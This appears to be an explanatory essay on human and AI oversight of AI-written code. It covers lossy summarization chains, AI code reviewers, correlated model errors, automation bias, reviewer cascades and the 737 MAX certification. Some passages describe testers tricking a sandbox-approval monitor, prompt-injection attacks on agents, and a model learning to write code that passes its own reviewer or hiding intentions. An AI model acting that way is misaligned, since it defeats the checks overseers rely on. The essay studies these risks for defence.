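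Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from every level. Some errors came from how the program divided the book. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point out that a detail in a mystery novel may matter only because of a much later event, and that a growing resentment may consist of hints too small for any chapter summary to mention.

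A person who checks a summary only against the summaries below it can't catch such an error. If the lower summary says that the man proposed marriage, a higher one that repeats this is faithful to its source. An overseer who checked a final report on the installment change only against the specialists' reports would likewise miss an error in those reports. The layers do let a reader who doubts a claim trace it down to the original passage.

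Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. But researchers still don't know which tasks people can safely break up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether recursive reward modeling and similar proposals, such as debate between AI systems, work for research tasks that are hard to supervise.

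### Experts who can only rule things out

A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial answers to estimate how often an AI system is right when no single expert can answer the questions.

Their method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different expert's field. For each question, they pick one expert at random and ask whether the answer is the option in that field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, but most experts say "no", which rules out only one option. If there are *K* options and a share *q* of the AI system's answers avoid the option that the expert ruled out, its estimated accuracy is

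(*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

If there are four options and the system avoids the ruled-out one 95% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%. The correction is needed because a wrong answer matches the ruled-out option only a third of the time.

A "no" contains less information than a full answer, so an equally precise estimate needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/accuracy times as many "no" answers as full answers, where *K* is the number of options and accuracy is how often the system is right. That is 3.5 times as many with four options and a system that is right 80% of the time, and 71 times as many with 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time.

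Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts, where "no" answers alone gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from full answers. On a small set of Japanese company reports from 16 industries, "no" answers gave an estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with 19.4% from full answers. In both tests, Yin and colleagues generated the experts' answers from the known correct ones instead of asking real experts, who make mistakes and whose fields overlap.

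The larger limitation for an overseer is that the method estimates a system's average accuracy and doesn't show whether a particular change is safe. Yin and colleagues suggest that it could help with debugging, by letting the engineers responsible for each component rule theirs out. That would work if the fault were inside a component, but in the case of the $200 refund, all the engineers could truthfully say that their own program does what it is supposed to.

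### What gets lost when reports summarize reports

When several specialists review a change, someone usually has to combine their reports for the overseer. An AI system could do this, perhaps in several steps.

A report can pass through several AI steps with little loss if the model is strong. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent briefs containing twelve facts through six AI steps, each of which saw only the previous message and had to restate all of it. With a strong model, at least 97% of the facts survived in every message format. With a very small model, between 61% and 82% did. Zeng also inserted a wrong name halfway through the small model's chains, and it remained at the end of 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format. This shows that a mistake made at one step can survive several later ones, but it doesn't test how carefully the model checks, because nothing in the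 messages could have revealed the right name.

But an overseer usually wants a report that is shorter than the work it describes, so each step has to leave something out. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this by having models solve math problems in several steps. In one version, each step after the first received only the previous step's message, and in the other it also received the original problem. In the worst case, gemma-3-12B solved 15% of the problems in the first version and 55.5% in the second, compared with 79.5% when it worked on each problem in one go.

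The loss depended heavily on the instructions. In a three-step version, the same model lost 36.5 percentage points when its first step had to list the numbers in the problem and the question, but only 7 points when that step also had to list every relationship between the numbers. The equivalent in code review might be a security report that lists five weaknesses but doesn't mention that an attacker could combine two of them. However, Bu and colleagues tested fairly small models, and the largest current models may lose less.

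Long documents cause a similar problem. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, which studies court records and novels, Ou and Lapata (2025) warn that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify invented content. Their summaries were generally more faithful when the model also received relevant passages from the original at each merge.

Rewriting can also make a cautious claim sound certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. One Claude model raised it in 20% of the medical examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Another language model judged the certainty. Its ratings matched the average human rating more closely than a typical human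 rater's did, although the raters often disagreed with one another. If the same happens in code review, a specialist may write that a change "appears safe" and the overseer may read a rewritten version that says it is safe.

The overseer may not notice that anything is wrong. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found texts that had gone through 100 rounds of AI rewriting more polished and credible than the originals, even though the rewritten texts conveyed the facts less well. A sensible review process would have fewer rounds, so the effect would presumably be smaller.

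Even an overseer who becomes suspicious of a report shouldn't try to correct it without going back to the source. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, studied models that debated answers or corrected their own. When a model rejected an earlier answer, its replacement was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the setting. These were mostly math problems, but in code review it is probably also safer to return the question to the specialist who read the code.

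### Who should check the joins

The refund fault gets through because nobody has to compare the refund program with the charging program. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation with eleven AI models. They gave two copies of a model half of the information each and let them exchange messages. The 32 tasks included finding routes and solving constraint puzzles, and a single copy with all the information could usually do them. Working in pairs cut the weakest models' success rate by about half, and the strongest models' by less.

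Pairs did best when one copy wrote down the facts from both halves, and what followed from them, before settling on an answer. This was the best single predictor of how much a pair lost. The pattern may partly reflect which tasks were easy, but Sun and colleagues also recovered a substantial part of the loss by telling the models to combine both views, rely only on stated facts, ask each other for missing information and recheck the answer. Which of these instructions helped most depended on the type of task.

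For the installment change, this suggests that somebody should write down what each program assumes about the others. The refund program assumes the customer has paid the full price, but the charging program allows for customers who have paid only half. The contradiction is easy to see when the two statements are side by side.

The person who does this needs the original code and the original request as well as the specialists' reports. Bu and colleagues found that showing the original problem again to just one step helped more when that step came after the information was lost than when it came before. This held for all seven models they tested. On one of the two problem sets, showing it to the earlier step was worse than not showing it at all.

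Checking the joins need not take much extra time. In the earlier example, two reviewers read 5,000 lines each and together catch 64% of the faults. Suppose the faults that involve both halves are all visible in the 1,000 lines where the halves exchange data, 500 in each. One reviewer could skip 500 lines elsewhere and read the other half's 500 instead. The pair would miss a few ordinary faults in the skipped lines but catch about 77% of all the faults without reading more. This works only if someone knows where the halves exchange data.

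Tomašev and colleagues propose rules that would settle who is responsible. Whoever hands out work should keep splitting it until someone can verify the result of each piece. Anyone who accepts a task remains answerable for all of it, including any pieces they pass on. If A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C, then B checks C's work and signs a report on it, and A checks that B did so properly. By this logic, whoever divides the installment change among reviewers is answerable for how the pieces fit together. That makes sense, because that person knows where the divisions are. The proposal is untested, though, and verifying every piece doesn't verify the whole. For example, the refund program would pass any test that someone wrote from its old specification.

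The agent that wrote the change can divide it up in seconds, but it would then decide what each reviewer sees. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious party can split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless. An overseer that lets the agent propose the division should have someone else check it, and should assign a reviewer who can read any part of the change to check how the pieces fit together.

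## Can AI reviewers supply the missing capacity?

A person who reads 500 lines an hour needs 20 hours to read the installment change. An AI reviewer can read it much faster, and a company can run hundreds of AI reviewers at once, so reading time is the easiest shortage for AI to fix. But review capacity counts only output that reviewers check to a stated standard, so it also depends on which faults AI reviewers find, how many false alarms they raise, and whether they miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

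Some companies use AI reviewers to write comments for a person who makes the decision. Others use a team of specialized AI reviewers whose findings are merged, or let AI reviewers approve work without a human. The performance figures for the three systems below come from the companies that built them.

### Comments for a human

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an AI model they developed, which reviews every code change at OpenAI. The model reads the edits, can open other files in the program and can run the code. It then posts comments, and whoever wrote the change decides what to do about them. With access to other files and the ability to run code, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw little beyond the edits. In the refund case, a reviewer who saw only the edits could not have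 noticed that the refund program was out of date if the agent had never touched it.

A reviewer that reports every suspicion finds more real faults but also raises more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues chose to have fewer alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want the model to post a comment only when

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

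Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check and has a 20% chance of being right, and a false alarm does another 5 minutes' worth of damage to developers' trust. The right-hand side is then 14 minutes. The comment is worth posting if the fault would waste two hours, because 20% of 120 minutes is 24 minutes, but not if it would waste half an hour.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. This rate is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because developers may ignore or postpone correct comments and act on wrong ones. Even the people who built the system find comments hard to judge. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalls dismissing comments that proved correct after an hour of investigation.

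An earlier OpenAI model, CriticGPT, critiqued code in 2024. Trębacz and colleagues write that it shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and didn't suit everyday use. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call its results mixed. CriticGPT outperformed individual humans, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

### A team of AI specialists

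Anthropic's Code Review system divides the work by type of fault. According to its documentation, several agents examine the change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks each suspected fault against what the code does and discards false alarms. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and attaches them to the relevant lines. It leaves approval to people. By default it looks for errors that would break the program in use, not for poor style or missing tests.

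Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports the company's own experience with AI review. The share of its code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. It flagged a single-line edit that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem.

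Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true rate of false alarms is probably higher, because an engineer can close a comment without marking it. The rise from 16% to 54% shows that changes now get more comments, but it doesn't measure how many serious faults human reviewers used to miss.

A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, so reviewing 400 changes a day would cost $6,000 to $10,000. Somebody also has to check the findings. If all 400 changes were under 50 lines, the system would raise about 200 issues a day. At three minutes each, checking them would take 10 of the five reviewers' 20 hours, unless the authors checked them.

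### Approval without a human

Meta's RADAR approves some low-risk code changes by itself. OpenAI's Auto-review does something similar for an agent's actions, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The agent runs in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can edit only certain files and can't use the internet. If it tries to do something outside these limits, such as fetch a web page, a second agent allows or denies the action based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely consequences.

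In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in OpenAI's own traffic, so it raised false alarms on at most 0.9%. Because a reviewer that approved everything would raise no false alarms, OpenAI also tested Auto-review on invented dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. It also denied 99.3% of actions prompted by three kinds of attack that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. That figure falls to 90.2% when OpenAI includes other attacks,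 such as those that delete or alter data, although the researchers often agreed with Auto-review that the actions it let through were not serious.

OpenAI's testers tricked Auto-review into approving some commands. It also never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and a model that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Auto-review saves people from constant interruptions, but the code the agent writes inside the sandbox still needs a reviewer.

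### Faster reviews and the same backlog

None of these figures show whether AI review helps people keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at a large multinational software company about this. They interviewed 24, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then analyzed survey responses from 2,590.

Most respondents (78%) said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse. Similarly, 68% said they reviewed faster with AI and 11% said they reviewed more slowly. But 56% had found it harder to keep up since AI began helping to write code, and 22% had found it easier. People with more use of or exposure to AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up on any of four measures, and those who personally used it reported slightly more difficulty.

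Both results can be true if the number of changes grows enough to outweigh the time saved on each review. Suppose AI makes each review 20% shorter while the number of changes rises by 35.7%, the latest estimate from Chen and Stratton's study. Reviewers then spend about 9% more time on reviews in total (1.357 × 0.8 ≈ 1.09).

Overloaded developers also have the most reason to try AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill eight hours a day. If AI users started with longer review queues, AI could help them a great deal and still leave them no better off than colleagues who don't use it.

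AI comments create some work of their own. Among developers who had seen such comments on changes they were reviewing, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid. Of these developers, 28% found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time, and 54% found that it missed important issues at least half the time. One interviewee described comments that sounded plausible but made no sense, which led people to change the code and introduce problems.

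The survey can't show how much each of these explanations matters. Newman and colleagues did not randomly assign developers to work with or without AI review, and only 1% of respondents had no experience of it. The improvements in speed and quality are developers' own impressions, and only 9% of those invited responded. A developer who sees AI catch a fault will reasonably conclude that reviews have improved, without knowing about the faults that both the developer and the AI missed.

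Respondents rated having authors or AI tools check a change before a colleague reviews it as the most helpful remedy. This reduces the work for scarce human reviewers if authors handle the AI's comments themselves.

### When people and AI do better together

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a way to divide fact-checking between people and AI that would be more accurate than either alone. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time.

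The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that agreed with the most common one. Confidence was 62% or lower for 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these 280 to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

People had to read only 15% of the sentences, which makes the method attractive to an overseer short of reviewers. But by these figures, the AI misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, so an overseer using this method would still need to check a sample of the cases in which the AI was confident.

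Showing people the AI's search results and quotations raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or confidence did not help on average, because people followed it too often when it was wrong. The equivalent in code review might be to show a reviewer the failing test or the two contradictory lines before revealing whether the AI would approve the change.

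When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with raters who had become more practiced, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Splitting the work between the raters and the AI by confidence was still more accurate than using either alone, at 90.3%.

The raters were not professional fact-checkers. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the measured gain is probably a little too high. The method works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and if people don't make the same mistakes as the AI.

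### Reviewers that miss the same faults

If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad changes and err independently, 4% of bad changes get past both. Two AI reviewers may have *correlated errors*, meaning they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance. The share of bad changes that gets past both is 20% multiplied by the chance that the second reviewer misses a change the first missed.

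| Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Bad changes that get past both, out of 100 | Extra bad changes the second reviewer stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4 | 16 |
| 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 100% (the same mistakes) | 20 | 0 |

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a measured intermediate case, using 150 errors planted in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the material, found 56 of them in a fresh session. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. The two models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 57%. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all errors, but 69% of those Claude had missed.

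Two Claude reviews together found only 64, so using a different model for the second review appears to help, though much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 simply being the better reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 64 by itself, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. A cheap model from a third company did no better than Claude. The experiment was small, all the material was in Korean, and Song did not check by hand whether the software had matched findings to errors correctly.

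Larger studies use multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, using a second company's model will provide less and less independence.

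Asking many models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guessers would do about as well if each question had four options.

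*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

These measurements may exaggerate the problem for AI reviewers. A multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong answer that would mislead people too, and an unlikely event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. Choosing the same wrong answer is also different from overlooking the same fault. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) explains that public records of code changes can't yet settle the question, because they rarely reveal which model wrote or reviewed a change and don't list its faults.

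Sometimes AI reviewers all miss the same fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that broke a medical coding rule. Under the rule, a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, can't be the patient's principal diagnosis. Four AI models each reviewed the code five times, and none caught the fault. More reviews by those models would probably not have helped, but someone who knew the rule, or a test based on it, could have caught the fault at once.

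### Models that favor their own work

An AI reviewer comparing two pieces of work may also prefer the wrong one. Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers were used as the key for grading other models, less accurate models got better marks than they deserved. A wrong answer counts as correct if the grader made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company. Goel and colleagues likewise found that AI judges favor models that resemble them.

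An AI reviewer might similarly prefer AI work to better human work. An overseer could measure this bias by giving the reviewer pairs of outputs whose quality experts had already judged. The bias could do harm because AI work can still fall short of what people produce. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

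Many companies nonetheless let AI check its own code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see this self-review as a problem. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. 74% also said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, but that can't reveal faults the AI didn't flag.

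OpenAI's code reviewer runs on the same underlying model as the agent that writes much of the company's code. Developers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments when the agent had written the entire change, compared with 53% when a human had written it. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on the agent's code. The gap could mean that the reviewer is worse at judging the model's own code, or that developers pay less attention to code they didn't write. Neither percentage includes faults that the model both introduced and overlooked, because those produce no comments. Trębacz also warns that a model could learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer.

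### What AI reviewers find and what they miss

AI reviewers are most useful for faults that a patient reader could find in the material itself, especially in places people don't look. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the authors' code. One said that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, and that the fault the AI reported there, if real, would make the paper's core data wrong.

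AI reviewers are worse at noticing omissions than errors. In Song's test, GPT-5.4 caught 58% of factual errors and 53% of internal contradictions, but only 21% of cases where a needed function was missing. Like the human specialists, an AI reviewer may therefore miss an early-repayment button that does nothing.

AI reviewers also lack knowledge that a team has never written down. *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) compared one AI method with past human reviews and found that the method missed about half of what people had caught. About a third of those misses concerned the conventions of a particular program, which the method was not meant to check. Newman and colleagues interviewed developers who had similar trouble in old or very large programs, where AI copied outdated patterns or couldn't find how a team had solved the same problem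 before. A company can fix part of this by writing down its rules, which also helps the AI that writes the code.

People are still needed to judge whether a change solves the right problem and whether its design makes sense. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted toward such questions. AI does not automatically free up time for this work, since 56% also said they spent more effort checking that changes addressed the right problem.

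AI can therefore do much of the reading, but it can supply less of the expertise. An overseer with 400 changes a day could have AI read them all and reserve the 20 human hours for serious findings, changes that depend on unwritten rules, and a random sample of the changes the AI passed.

The overseer should collect the AI reviewer's comments as well as its verdicts. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. At its high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 of them. In 16 of those 28 reviews it had correctly described the defect, and an overseer who collected only the verdicts would have missed those warnings.

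## How does deference to trusted experts fail?

An overseer with 20 hours to read 400 code changes has to take a reviewer's word for most of them, whether the reviewer is a person or an AI. This deference may look irrational.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that deferring to an expert is often rational. Suppose a security specialist has good reasons to believe that a change is safe. The overseer doesn't have those reasons and might not understand them, but may have good reasons to believe that the specialist has done the necessary work. For Hardwig, that is enough to make the overseer's belief rational. Even a lesser expert usually knows more than a layperson, and people believe far more than they could check. Someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder beliefs.

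Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 of the events they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig adds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A layperson may also refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or has given in to pressure from colleagues. Other experts can worry less about these problems because they can test the argument itself. An overseer can ask a second expert to check the first, but then has to trust the second.

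### Approving without time to check

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An overseer can lose real authority while still holding formal authority.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects are good. If the superior succeeds, she picks her favorite. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his own favorite and she approves it. Rubber-stamping is rational here because his favorite is worth something to her on average, while a project she picked blindly could be a disaster.

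Suppose her favorite project is worth 100 to her, his is worth 60 to her on average, and each has a 50% chance of learning which projects are good. Her expected value is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 60 = 65

Then her workload grows and her chance of learning falls to 20%. If his chance stays at 50%, her expected value falls to 44. His recommendation goes through unchecked in 40% of cases instead of 25%, although she can still overrule him.

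Aghion and Tirole also find a benefit in overload. The subordinate has more reason to do the research when his superior is less likely to overrule him. If his chance of learning rises to 80%, her expected value recovers to 58.4. In their model, an organization should always give each superior enough subordinates to overload her somewhat.

That benefit may not exist with an AI reviewer, which probably doesn't try harder when the overseer has less time to overrule it. The model also assumes that the subordinate's favorite project doesn't harm the superior. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one option is harmful, and the superior withholds approval until the subordinate shows evidence that the proposed project isn't the harmful one. An overseer with no time to read a payment program could similarly require a test result showing that the program doesn't charge customers twice.

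Urgency has much the same effect as overload. A superior investigates for less time when a decision will lose its value sooner, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves immediately.

An overseer can look for rubber-stamping by comparing approval times. If a 2,000-line change takes no longer to approve than a 20-line one, nobody is reading the long one properly. The rate at which the overseer overrules reviewers is a less reliable sign. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected.

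### Relying too much on a machine

People sometimes accept a machine's answer even when they could check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, such as an AI reviewer's false alarm. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

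The safety report cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with more favorable attitudes toward AI also corrected fewer errors.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The academy group switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. The experiment did not test for errors of omission, which may matter more in code review, where reviewers can assume code is clean because the AI flagged nothing.

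It isn't clear that more time would help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites some research in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and some in which they relied on it less. The number of other things a person has to attend to may matter more. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is high.

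*Trusting the Tool* reviews research that found people rely less on a machine if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

Recording a decision first also lets an overseer measure the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of how often people abandon a correct judgment after seeing a wrong one from the machine. But deciding first on a long code change means reading all of it, which uses up the time that AI was supposed to save. An overseer could do this for a small sample of changes. A sign of omission errors that takes less work to check is that human reviewers report faults only where the AI has commented.

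This research is about people who rely on machines, so it applies more directly to AI oversight than the work on Congress does. But much of it concerns short judgments about one image or warning, and reviewers may behave differently when they read code for an hour.

### Reviewers who copy one another

Several reviewers can agree on a verdict even though only the first two had any real influence on it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, give the example of a referee who learns that another journal rejected a paper. Since the referee's own judgment is imperfect, the earlier rejection is a reason to reject. A third referee who hears of two rejections has an even stronger reason. An *informational cascade* begins when people rationally follow those before them regardless of their own information.

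Suppose reviewers judge a change one after another, and the change is equally likely to be good or bad. Each reviewer's own reading is right two times in three, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. The first reviewer follows their own reading. The second gives the same verdict if their own reading agrees with it, and otherwise tosses a coin, because the evidence is evenly balanced.

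Suppose the first two reviewers approve the change. The chance of this is 5/9 if the change is good and 2/9 if it is bad. If the third reviewer's own evidence favors "bad" by 2 to 1, the two approvals still favor "good" by 5 to 2. Together they favor "good" by 5 to 4, so the third reviewer approves. Later reviewers know that the third would have approved either way, so they learn nothing from that approval. They face the same choice as the third reviewer, and they approve too.

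The first two reviewers therefore agree on the right verdict with probability 5/9 and on the wrong one with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first. The chance that a long sequence settles on the wrong verdict is

(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%

A long line of reviewers is hardly more accurate than one reviewer working alone, who would be wrong 33% of the time. A majority vote of 11 reviewers who judged the change independently would be wrong only about 12% of the time.

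The reviewers could also reach 12% if each saw what the earlier ones had found in their own readings, because the eleventh could then use all 11 readings. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a wrong run can then reverse, since a reviewer who goes along with the majority still adds a reading to the common pool. They also show that new public information can easily break a cascade, because the cascade rests on so little evidence. In code review, a single failed test might be enough to break one.

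A team could prevent most copying by hiding verdicts until everyone has submitted one. If it shows them sooner, it can check for copying by measuring how often reviewers disagree. Two independent reviewers with this accuracy would disagree on about 44% of changes. Later reviewers are probably copying if they almost never contradict the first two when they can see those verdicts, but often do when they can't.

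AI reviewers are easier to keep apart than people, who talk to one another, because a company can run each AI review in a separate session with no access to the others. Separate sessions prevent copying, but they don't make reviewers independent if their errors are correlated. An AI reviewer that does see earlier verdicts may give them more or less weight than the rational reviewers in the theoretical model would.

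### Reviewers with something to gain

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors bought securities backed by thousands of home loans that they couldn't examine themselves. Many relied on credit-rating agencies, which judged how likely a security was to pay out as promised. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could switch agencies, so an agency that gave lower ratings than its competitors risked losing customers.

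The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 Moody's gave this rating to about 30 every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

The commission blamed the agency's pursuit of market share and pressure from the firms that paid for its ratings. But it also blamed faulty models and a lack of resources, so an agency with no financial stake in its ratings might still have made many of the same mistakes. The agencies' interests gave them less reason to find those mistakes.

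An overseer who knows a reviewer's bias can partly allow for it, as the floor does in the signalling model. Investors had a harder task, because they could see who paid for a rating but not how much that had changed it. They could have watched for a rating agency giving top ratings so quickly that it had little time to check them, or becoming more lenient as competition for customers increased.

An AI reviewer earns no fee, so the comparison applies more to the company that sells it than to the AI itself. That company may prefer a reviewer that developers find pleasant to use, and developers who choose their own reviewer may choose a lenient one.

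An author can also seek approval by running the same AI reviewer repeatedly. Suppose the reviewer approves a bad change 20% of the time. If each run were independent, an author who could submit the change up to five times and keep the best result would get it approved 67% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. An overseer could detect this practice from a log of every run, including the rejections.

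### Who reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX

Some overseers go further and let the maker of a product approve parts of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft, lets certain Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, do some of this work on its behalf. In that role they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests instead of Boeing's.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

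*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how information about MCAS moved through Boeing and the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". The following year, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, because they feared that calling it new would lead to "greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's authorized representatives agreed to the plan.

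On March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. It could activate at lower speeds and move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 degrees before. The same morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign.

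The FAA originally kept the right to approve the two safety assessments that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it handed approval of one to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the latest version of the other, asked for corrections, and let Boeing approve the corrected version. By then it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans. It certified the aircraft that March.

| Who | What they reviewed or decided | What was missing |
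|---|---|---|
| Boeing's authorized representatives | Most certification plans and the final versions of both safety assessments | Adequate independence from Boeing |
| FAA certification engineers | Earlier versions of the safety assessments | Knowledge of the redesign |
| FAA flight-test staff | The redesigned MCAS, during test flights | The 2012 simulator result |
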